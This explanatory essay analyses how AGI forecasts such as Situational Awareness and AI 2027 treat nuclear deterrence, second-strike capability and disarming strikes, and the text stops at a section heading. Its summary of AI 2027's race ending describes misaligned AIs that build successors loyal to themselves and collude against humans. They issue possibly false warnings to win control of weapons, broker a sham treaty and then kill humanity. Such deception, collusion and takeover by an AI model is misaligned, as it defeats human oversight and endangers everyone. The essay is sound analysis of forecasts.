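# Nuclear Deterrence in AGI Scenario Forecasts, 2023–2026

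## Nuclear deterrence and the scenarios compared

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states own nuclear weapons, and fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why the largest of them have never fought an all-out war with one another. Since 2023, a few AI researchers and forecasters have published long accounts, with dates, of how AI might exceed human ability. These accounts often end with one country or one AI system in charge of everything. Nuclear weapons are a problem for such accounts, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities has little reason to accept the enemy's terms. Some forecasters explain how AI would remove this obstacle, and others avoid the subject.

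### Deterrence by retaliation

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) write that during the cold war, either superpower could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike if it attacked. To deter an attack, a defender needs enough weapons, and a working way to order their use, to survive the worst attack the enemy can mount. It does not need to stop the attack or win the war that follows. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack "second-strike capability". In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy called it the central pillar of nuclear deterrence.

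Winter-Levy pointed out in the same interview that nuclear deterrence leaves room for coercion, intense competition and even outright war. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that both sides took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. So a nuclear-armed state can lose a lot to a stronger rival without firing a nuclear missile, and a scenario in which such a state yields is not necessarily wrong about deterrence.

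A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's whole nuclear arsenal before the rival can use it. The difficulty is destroying or disabling all of it. Britain normally has one missile submarine at sea, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it carries about 40 warheads of 100 kilotons, each several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A strike that destroyed every other British weapon but missed that submarine would have failed.

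Destroying all of a rival's missile submarines gets harder as their number grows. If a rival has five at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each one before it fires, the chance of sinking all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one survives to retaliate. Even with a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, the chance of retaliation is about 5%. This calculation assumes that the hunts are independent, which they may not be. A new sensor that could find one submarine in deep water could probably find the other four, so a single breakthrough in detection might matter more than decades of steady improvement.

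### Silos, mobile launchers and submarines

A weapon's chance of surviving an attack depends mostly on whether the attacker knows where it is. A silo is a hardened shaft in the ground and cannot move, so an attacker needs accuracy and enough warheads to destroy it but does not need to search for it. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads make silos more vulnerable, since one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, as Kristensen and Korda note.

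Leaders who depend on silos therefore feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. They may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. Russia and the United States have used this reasoning for decades to justify keeping missiles on high alert. China appears to be developing the ability to launch on warning too. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Officially, China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

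A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries a nuclear missile and survives by moving and hiding, so it is vulnerable while parked at its base. The blogger pimpale observes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that satellite tracking of these vehicles becomes critical only once the defender has raised its alert level and sent them out onto roads and into shelters. An attack without warning would catch many of them at their bases.

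Ballistic missile submarines carry nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden. For most of the larger nuclear powers, they are the best insurance against a disarming strike. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 970 of the roughly 1,370 warheads on deployed US ballistic missiles are on submarines and the other 400 are in silos. British patrols have reportedly lengthened to between 150 and 200 days in recent years. But a submarine in port is about as easy to find as a silo, and a good part of every fleet is in port, so an attacker would have to hunt well under the full fleet at sea. Two of the 14 US boats are probably in long-term maintenance at any given time, and one or two more are often undergoing shorter work. Britain and France each have one of their four boats in overhaul.

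Strategists call the long contest between concealment and detection the hider-finder competition. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point explains why superintelligent AI might settle it in the finder's favour. AI could make submarines visible and mobile missiles easier to locate by combining many sensors and reading very faint signals. But the article argues that the hider would gain too, for instance from underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, so AI would speed up the contest without ending it. Any scenario in which one state disarms another has to assume that the finder wins by enough that almost none of the other state's nuclear weapons survive.

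### The nine arsenals

The table shows the January 2026 estimates that Kristensen and Korda compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). "Stockpile" covers warheads that a military could use, "deployed" covers those on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and "total" is the stockpile plus retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total | Ballistic missile submarines |
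|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | 13 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | 14 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | 6 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | 4 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | 4 launched, 3 potentially operational |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 (5 diesel-electric boats may carry nuclear cruise missiles) |
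| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 operational |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists page updated with data for early 2026, gives the same stockpiles and totals. The same two analysts lead both efforts, so this is weaker confirmation than an independent source would provide. The numbers are also getting harder to check. The New START treaty, which had obliged the United States and Russia to share data on their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. France announced the same year that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile.

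A warhead count is a poor guide to second-strike capability. Pakistan has 170 warheads to Britain's 225, but it stores them apart from their launchers and has no missile submarines, whereas Britain always keeps an armed missile submarine at sea.

China matters most here because the scenarios are mainly about a race between the United States and China. It has about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States and stores most of them away from their launchers. Kristensen and Korda estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that perhaps 34 are deployed. US officials have told them privately that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry nuclear warheads. On paper, China's arsenal is a much smaller target than Russia's, but it is growing. The US Defense Department reports that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and Kristensen and Korda expect the stockpile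 to keep rising over the coming decade. Even a strike that disarmed China completely would leave Russia with 4,400 usable warheads.

### AGI, superintelligence and the lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that comes from AI systems doing AI research. A lead is how far ahead, in time, one AI project is of its nearest rival.

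The AI race affects nuclear deterrence through the lead one state has over another. Navies and missile forces change slowly. The next class of US missile submarine will not make its first patrol before 2031, and the next US land-based missile is at least four years late. A six-month lead in a technology would ordinarily hardly affect a nuclear balance. In the fastest of the scenarios, however, AI goes from automating its own research to superintelligence in less than a year, so a six-month lead might mean that one state has superintelligence and the other does not. The state that is behind may then want to act before the gap widens, for example by threatening to sabotage the leader's AI projects, an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

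### The texts and their kinds

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to The Free Press, he had just lost his job at OpenAI and wanted to warn Americans that AI was the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb. The 165-page essay argues a case and projects a timeline in which machines become smarter than people by the end of the decade. According to Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* page, the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" rests on the claim that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* later reviewed the forecasts and found the narratives with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Forecasts of how a nuclear-armed government would react to a rival's AI therefore call for care, because that reaction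 is a political question.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published the second text, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. It is a scenario forecast, meaning a dated, step-by-step story of the future that they present as plausible, not certain. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as it automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, with China a few months behind. Near the end, the story splits into two versions, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

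A takeover story is a scenario in which AI systems, rather than a state, end up in control. The race ending of *AI 2027* is one, and other writers have published standalone takeover stories. Such a story needs only one workable route to AI control, so its author can choose the route with the least resistance. Most authors would prefer one that avoids a confrontation with nuclear forces.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. Its announcement describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises the plan as a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a decade of cautious work to make the technology safe.

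### What a silence is worth

All four kinds of text can leave out nuclear weapons, but the omission means something different in each. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence brings decisive military advantage, even against rivals with nuclear weapons. If he doesn't address part of a rival's arsenal, such as its submarines, his argument has a gap that a critic can fairly ask him to fill.

A story follows one path and leaves out most of what its writers believe. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with four others, said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that he thought it valuable to work through a specific course of events in detail, even an unlikely one. A story with ten independent turning points, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of going exactly as written. So when *AI 2027* shows a government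 responding to a threat in a particular way, its writers need not believe that the government probably would.

The dates need similar handling. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote to the scenario that it shows roughly their mode, the single most likely timing, and that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. Kokotajlo and colleagues also credit the blogger Scott Alexander with rewriting their material in an engaging way and with the fun parts of the story, so a vivid detail may be there to keep people reading. An author might also think about nuclear war at length and then leave it out because it would have taken over the plot.

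None of this excuses every omission. An omission is a flaw when the scenario's ending depends on nuclear weapons staying unused. If a country loses its independence, or everybody dies, while thousands of warheads are ready to fire, the scenario needs to explain why nobody launched them, whatever its authors privately think.

A recommended path carries a different risk, because its events are chosen partly for being desirable. If nuclear weapons go unused through the 2030s in such a path, readers have to work out whether the plan's measures would bring that about or whether it is only a hope. In a comment under the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader complained to the AI Futures Project about a political assumption of this sort, that by 2028 leaders will see AI and the rivalry with China as a single problem. The commenter doubted that politicians connect the two at all.

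The texts treat nuclear arsenals in four ways. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a state with a long enough lead in superintelligence neutralises its rival's deterrent. In *AI 2027*, the two powers surpass their old arsenals through an AI-driven arms buildup and then agree to a treaty. In the takeover scenarios, the AI avoids confronting the arsenals by winning in ways that give no government an obvious moment to launch. In the slower scenarios, the weapons stay in place while AI advances under restraint, which presumably works only as long as no state gets far enough ahead to threaten another's arsenal.

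## The claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that a state with superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Goldstein and Salib count him among the few commentators on military AGI who discuss nuclear deterrence explicitly. If he is right, they write, the first nuclear-armed state to develop AGI would quickly become the only nuclear-armed state, and it could demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

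The argument starts from a forecast that AI systems will learn to do AI research by about 2027 and that their research will produce superintelligence within roughly another year. Superintelligence would then get through decades of military research in a few years, so a state that reached it a year or two before its rival would have weapons a generation better. Aschenbrenner thinks such weapons would be good enough to disarm the rival.

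His background is in economics and AI, which may be why he argues the AI steps in far more detail than the military ones. According to Aalborg University, he worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superhuman AI, and later founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion.

### From automated research to better weapons

In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to match or beat the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. They would not have to be good at everything, because AI researchers do their whole job on a computer: they read papers, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results. He estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading AI company when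 he wrote.

He estimates that better algorithms already make AI about three times more efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. He thinks the automated researchers could fit that decade of progress into one year. That would be a jump as big as the one from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), starting from systems that already match human experts.

The most serious of the objections Aschenbrenner answers, in his view, is that automated researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than human researchers have. His friend James Bradbury raised a version of this objection, arguing that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet add little to progress at the leading companies because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most of those academics worked on the wrong problems and did not know what the companies know, and that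 automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. He expects only a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in research effort. He also gives a slower version, in which parts of the job take longer to automate and superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2029.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives these steps some support in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of the company's code and might be one or two years from building its own successor. He has a commercial interest in people believing this, and writing code is only part of doing research. Still, 19 months after Aschenbrenner predicted an intelligence explosion in the late 2020s, at least one insider considered it plausible.

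The step from superintelligence to weapons gets much less argument. Aschenbrenner expects a billion superintelligent scientists, engineers and technicians to do a century's worth of human research in a few years. He asks readers to imagine the military history of the twentieth century happening in less than ten years. Armies would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Robot factories would meanwhile multiply, so the leading state would have more weapons as well as better ones.

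His reason for expecting fast AI research does not apply to weapons. Software can improve inside a data centre, but somebody has to build submarine sensors and missile interceptors and test them in the sea or the air. He argues that robots will do this work, because their main limitation is software, which superintelligence could fix. But he concedes that robots "might cause a few years of delay", which is longer than some of the leads he considers decisive. The delay would affect the rival too, so the gap between the two states might remain, but the rival would still have a few more years to build defences or to attack.

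### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. In *Situational Awareness* he notes that Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops and tanks as the US-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many soldiers as an entrenched defender. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, made up of guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights.

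He writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. He doesn't explain how he gets this figure, but the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. If superintelligence does a century of military research in ten years, each year of lead is worth ten years of progress, so a lead of two or three years gives the same 20-to-30-year gap as in 1991.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guessed that biology would advance at about the same pace, with 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He was "very skeptical" of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and hardware designs have to go through a minimum number of rounds. If the same is true of weapons, a six-month lead would give a country about five years of military progress. That would be useful in a war, but it is much smaller than the gap between the coalition and Iraq.

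The comparison also supports only a claim about conventional war. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition could win without destroying every Iraqi tank. A lead big enough to win battles easily might still be too small to disarm a nuclear power.

### How the rival would lose its arsenal

*Situational Awareness* argues in one five-sentence paragraph that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner names better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and better missile defence, and adds that superintelligence might come up with something else entirely.

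Aschenbrenner writes that better sensor networks and analysis could locate mobile launchers and "even the quietest current nuclear submarines". Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, listed finding both among the requirements of a disarming strike, or "splendid first strike". Aschenbrenner does not say what signal the sensors would pick up, or what would sink the submarines once the attacker had found them. His claim also covers only "current" submarines, and a rival with good AI of its own might build quieter ones.

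Aschenbrenner writes that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones, with advances in stealth, could slip behind enemy lines, find the rival's nuclear forces, sabotage them and "decapitate" them. In nuclear strategy, decapitation means killing the leaders who can order a launch, or cutting them off from their forces. The drones could presumably reach silos, warhead stores, submarines in port and launchers parked at their bases. They would be much less useful against submarines on patrol, so that part of the plan still depends on the sensors. If the drones were in place before anybody noticed them, the rival would have no incoming missiles to detect and no obvious moment to launch its own.

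Aschenbrenner expects missile defence to stop whatever the rival still managed to fire, through better targeting and, if robot factories multiply as he predicts, thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. His real-world example is Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted "99%" (his quotation marks). Even at that rate, three missiles would get through, and if each carried a nuclear warhead, they could destroy three cities.

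Aschenbrenner does not combine the three methods, but his case would be stronger if he did, because none of them would have to be perfect. If sensors and drones let an attacker disable 95% of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 90 would survive, and a defence that stopped 99% of those would let about one through. An attacker might still be unwilling to lose one city, but methods with these success rates are more plausible than a single method that works every time.

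The last possibility he mentions is a completely new technology, such as one for "remotely deactivating all the nukes". He describes no mechanism, so the claim is hard to argue with. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right that AGI will nullify deterrence, but they remain unsure, partly because nuclear weapons are simple machines that nobody can hack directly. They also warn against assuming that AI will be able to do anything, however difficult.

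In the paragraph, Aschenbrenner does not mention the satellites and radars that detect an attack, or the possibility that a rival would launch on warning. He also leaves out what new technology might do for the defender. Elsewhere in the chapter, he predicts that new kinds of nuclear weapon might enlarge arsenals by orders of magnitude and reach their targets undetected, and he expects new weapons and defences to upset deterrence "rapidly and repeatedly". Undetectable delivery would defeat the missile defences he describes. A state might therefore be able to disarm its rival one year but not the next, so his forecast seems to imply a temporary advantage more than a permanent one.

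### How sure he is, and how long a lead he thinks is enough

Aschenbrenner states the disarming claim with varying confidence. He first writes that "it seems likely" and describes means that "could" work. He begins the next paragraph with "It would simply be no contest" and ends it by claiming that a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance", without giving further evidence in between. It is probably fairest to hold him to the hedged version, that a state with a lead of about two years would more likely than not be able to disarm a nuclear rival.

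He is less sure about shorter leads, but he thinks it "plausible" that a lead of mere months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast. A few months would not be enough to field a new generation of weapons, but they might separate an AI system about as smart as a human from one that is much smarter, and perhaps the smarter system would be enough by itself. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he compares this to the Spanish conquests of the early 1500s, when a few hundred men with better technology and more cunning diplomacy overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires.

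He lists three capabilities that this short lead could provide: superhuman hacking that shuts down enemy militaries, drone swarms that threaten to kill every enemy leader and official along with their families, and engineered diseases for which the attacker might withhold the cure. Only the hacking would directly stop a missile from launching. The drones and diseases are terrible threats, but a state with a working arsenal can answer them with a nuclear threat. His argument about a lead of months is therefore mostly about coercion, and it doesn't show that the leading state could disarm a rival.

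Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years for a different reason, safety. A country that far ahead could stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that it can control its AI systems. With a lead of two months, he writes, there would be "no margin at all for safety", and the United States would almost certainly race on. Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner's plan for the US government to take over the leading AI companies depends on AI remaining controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has since weakened his optimism about this. The disarming claim also depends on controllable AI, because a government that sends billions of autonomous drones after a rival's nuclear weapons has to be sure that it controls the AI directing them. A government in a close race has the least time to check this.

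He also does not assume that the United States will get a two-year lead. He argues that China could catch up by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms. He writes that China built roughly as much new electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total. Security at American AI companies was so poor in 2024 that he thought theft would be trivial. China might even steal a finished automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. He thinks the United States will have the lead it needs to disarm a rival only if the companies greatly improve their security.

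### Close races and the offer to China

If the two sides are close, Aschenbrenner expects an extremely dangerous period in which "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". A footnote in *Situational Awareness* shows that he means strikes on an enemy's AI data centres, rather than on its nuclear arsenal, the usual meaning in discussions of nuclear weapons. States would want to disable the data centres before the enemy could use them to develop missile defences or drone swarms and leave everyone else permanently behind. He does not say whether these attacks would be conventional or nuclear, or what the victim would do next. He also notes that many analysts expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, about when he expects AGI, and he sees a real chance that the race will end during a world war.

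He doubts that a treaty could prevent this. He contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons. A country that cheated by building more would have gained little, since the other could still have destroyed it. With AI, a secret crash programme might produce a decisive lead within months, so each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat too.

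The logic is sound if a lead of months is decisive, but that is the least supported part of his case. If a state needs a two-year lead to disarm its rival, as the Gulf War comparison suggests, inspectors would have much longer to catch cheating and the other side would have longer to respond. A treaty would still be hard to negotiate and enforce, but it would not be unstable for the reason he gives.

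Aschenbrenner's alternative is for the United States and its allies to get well ahead and then make a deal. Once the United States is clearly going to win decisively, it would offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner compares this to the American offer to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime. He thinks China would accept because it would know it could not win. He says he would rather make the offer than face a standoff or a last-ditch Chinese attempt to sabotage Western AI projects.

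The offer of noninterference shows that Aschenbrenner is not recommending a disarming strike. The United States would have the ability to carry one out, and that would make China's position hopeless. But China would realise that the United States was going to win at about the same time as the United States did, which is also when China would have the most reason to attack the data centres. It would have to accept a promise from a country that would soon be able to break it without consequences. At present, China does not need such a promise because it has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner does not say whether China would keep them under the deal, or what would make the United States keep its promise.

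### Amodei's two essays

Amodei wants democracies to have a similar lead, but *Machines of Loving Grace* doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The essay (October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*) is mostly about the benefits of AI. In a section on peace, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI by securing its chip supply, building quickly and denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing than to "fight a superior foe". Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand.

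He doesn't say what military superiority would mean against a country with nuclear weapons. Perhaps he means only the kind of upper hand democracies had in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up with its arsenal intact. In that case China or Russia could turn down the bargain and still be safe from invasion, so the offer would have to be attractive enough to win them over without a threat. If the threat is supposed to be irresistible, military superiority has to include the ability to defeat a nuclear arsenal, and he makes no case for that. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the strategy as fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests. He notes that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and adversaries who see it that way would be slow to trust the offer.

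In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says one of his fears is that an autocracy, most likely China, will use AI to conquer or control other countries. He considers the objection that a target country could threaten nuclear retaliation, and replies that he is "not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent" against such an opponent.

Amodei suggests three ways nuclear deterrence might fail. AI might find and strike submarines. It might run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure, so that they fail to act when it matters. Or it might mount a cyberattack on the satellites that detect missile launches. He doesn't explain the purpose of the cyberattack, but it would presumably be to stop the target country from launching on warning.

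The table compares his passage with Aschenbrenner's.

| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Amodei, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenal at risk | That of the leading state's rival | The democracies' own |
| Submarines | Better sensors could locate them | AI might detect and strike them |
| Mobile launchers | Better sensors could locate them | Nothing |
| Leaders and operators | Drones could decapitate nuclear forces; nothing on operators | Influence operations against operators |
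| Early warning | Nothing | Cyberattack on launch-detection satellites |
| Missile defence | Thousands of interceptors per missile | Nothing |
| Likelihood | Disarming "seems likely" | Possible, and perhaps not feasible |

Submarines are the only target that both men name. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence could persuade generals, which is close to the idea of manipulating operators, but he is listing ways to overthrow the US government and does not apply the idea to a foreign arsenal. Neither man cites technical work on submarine detection or nuclear command systems in these passages.

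Amodei also raises two possibilities in which a fully working nuclear arsenal fails to protect its owner. An autocracy might take over a country using only surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. Or it might attack with a drone swarm, betting that the defender would not respond with nuclear weapons. Such an attack could be more severe than an ordinary one but less severe than a nuclear one, and he is unsure whether a democracy would start a nuclear war to stop it, even at a substantial risk of conquest. These seem to be his strongest points because they require no breakthrough in finding submarines, though neither involves disarming the defender.

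Amodei's claim is much weaker than Aschenbrenner's and needs much less evidence. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that AI could defeat a country's deterrent. A government that relies on the deterrent should find that alarming, and Amodei concludes roughly this when he says the stakes are too high to take the risk. But an attacker who believed the same estimate would face a nine in ten chance of nuclear retaliation, and would be reckless to strike. Amodei's doubts about deterrence are therefore a good reason to make nuclear forces more secure, but not evidence that a disarming strike would probably succeed. He recommends that nuclear-armed democracies improve the security of their forces, while warning that this may not be enough.

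Amodei's advice is also one-sided. He wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and to deny China chips so that democracies have a few extra years. If AI makes the American deterrent doubtful, it must make the much smaller Chinese one even more doubtful, and Chinese planners can draw that conclusion from his essay. He comes close to this point in a footnote, where he writes that differing assessments of the nuclear deterrent might change the game theory of nuclear conflict "in a destabilizing manner". If Chinese leaders believed they were about to lose their deterrent, they might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

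## How AI 2027 treats nuclear weapons in its two endings

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, American officials begin to worry in August 2027 that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. In both of the scenario's endings, the United States and China rapidly build new weapons until their AI systems negotiate a treaty, and neither country tries to destroy the other's nuclear arsenal.

AI 2027 is mostly about AI research and company politics. About ten sentences, some in footnotes, concern nuclear weapons. They are fairly specific about how nuclear deterrence might end but include almost nothing about what happens to the weapons.

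### The questions of August 2027

By August 2027 in the story, AI systems do most of the research at OpenBrain, the leading American company, and its algorithms improve 25 times faster than they would without AI. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, gets a tenfold speed-up and is two months behind. American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20%, while China has 10%, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

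Defence officials in Washington begin to take seriously possibilities that were hypothetical a year earlier. They ask whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in AI hacking would be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The President wonders whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks. According to a footnote, the armed forces have so far tried only older models, for data analysis and surveillance. Diplomats ask whether the two countries could avoid a nuclear war if AI were about to overturn deterrence.

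Nobody in the story answers these questions. The diplomats think past nuclear treaties could be a starting point for an agreement on AI, and that large data centres would be hard to hide from inspectors. But the administration would rather extend its lead than sign a treaty, and it does not take up China's overtures.

The slowdown ending partly answers the question about hacking. By December 2027, both countries have moved their AI work to well-guarded sites, and their hackers are deadlocked. Two months later the United States has the better AI, and its attacks slow Chinese research by 40%, a figure that includes the time China spends defending itself. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an older theoretical paper, which they take to predict that better AI will eventually favour the defender in cyberwarfare. The American attacks fall far short of blinding China, but the scenario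 never shows anyone attacking a nuclear command network, which is a different target from a data centre.

Officials also ask the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres, as a last resort if the American lead is in danger. By then, about 60% of China's AI computing power is at a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which AI 2027 calls the largest in the world. Bombing the site would therefore mean attacking the grounds of a nuclear power plant in a country with nuclear weapons. AI 2027 doesn't comment on this, and nobody carries out the plan in either ending.

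### The race ending: an arms buildup run by AI

The story splits in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones they tried to give it. In the race ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. China's leader realises that advanced American AI could topple his government and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The President turns him down because the United States is winning.

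Agent-5 could perhaps seize power before the end of 2027, but it waits, partly because humans still have nuclear weapons. In 2028 it warns the American military that China is using AI to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and missile interceptors, and to prepare an "AI-assisted nuclear first strike". It promises to supply, within a few months, weapons that can resist anything China produces. American commanders had been uneasy about taking humans out of the loop, but now they speed up the use of Agent-5 in their forces and in the arms industry. In Beijing, Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States.

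By this time Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, have agreed to support each other against the humans. Both gain if frightened governments give them factories and weapons to run. AI 2027 does not say whether either country was preparing a first strike, so the warnings may be true, exaggerated or made up. They would probably work in any case, because a government can hardly ignore a credible report that it is about to lose its deterrent. In this ending, the fear of a disarming strike persuades people to hand over control.

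In a footnote, AI 2027 gives what it calls a very incomplete list of the weapons that Agent-5 offers. The weapon most relevant to deterrence is a fleet of undersea drones that would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, "ready to attack in unison to neutralize a second-strike". AI 2027 guesses that the United States might need "perhaps a few thousand" of them. China has six ballistic missile submarines and Russia has 13, so 3,000 drones would be about 160 per submarine, though presumably most of them would be searching at any given time.

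This fills a gap in Aschenbrenner's account, because a drone already following a submarine can also attack it. Attacking all the submarines at once also makes sense, because news of an attack on one might lead the others to launch their missiles. But AI 2027 does not explain how a drone would detect a quiet submarine, or how it would receive the attack order under water.

The other ideas on the list could help with a disarming strike, though they aren't designed for one. A few spies could smuggle in large numbers of small explosive drones and launch them at data centres and military bases from a few kilometres away. The drones could presumably damage submarines in port and mobile launchers parked at their bases. Agent-5 would also run espionage operations and analyse American intelligence, a job that now occupies close to a million people. The analysis might help to locate launchers that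 had left their bases. Under "command and control", AI 2027 describes Agent-5 as proving in wargames to be by far the best strategist the United States has, but doesn't specify whether Agent-5's role would extend to nuclear forces.

Agent-5 presents these weapons as a way to resist China, but undersea drones protect American cities only if they attack before the Chinese submarines fire. If the Chinese government found out about them, it would have good reason to believe the United States was planning a first strike. The two AIs' warnings could therefore come true simply because both governments acted on them.

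By 2029 both countries are "bristling with new weapons". Insect-sized drones can poison soldiers before anybody notices them, and bird-sized drones hunt the insect-sized ones. Both new interceptors for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and new ICBMs that are harder to intercept exist. AI 2027 does not say whether the new interceptors could stop the new ICBMs. It also does not say whether anybody built the undersea drones, though factories in the special economic zones could have made them, since they turn out a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether either country could still retaliate after a surprise attack in 2029.

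With AI systems advising both sides, the two governments then agree to end the buildup and use AI peacefully for everyone's benefit. The AIs propose the central provision, which is that each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be for both countries to flourish. In a ceremony under international monitoring, the United States swaps the chips that run Agent-5 for chips that run Consensus-1, and China does much the same. AI 2027 quotes the slogan "trust, but verify", which Ronald Reagan used about nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union.

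The treaty is a sham, because Consensus-1 is a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, made to avoid fighting each other. Inspectors can confirm that a new chip has replaced an old one, but they can't tell from this what goals the AI running on it has. The treaty stops the production of new weapons, but AI 2027 mentions no cuts to existing warheads. It also mentions no nuclear launches when Consensus-1 kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030.

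### The slowdown ending: three strategies

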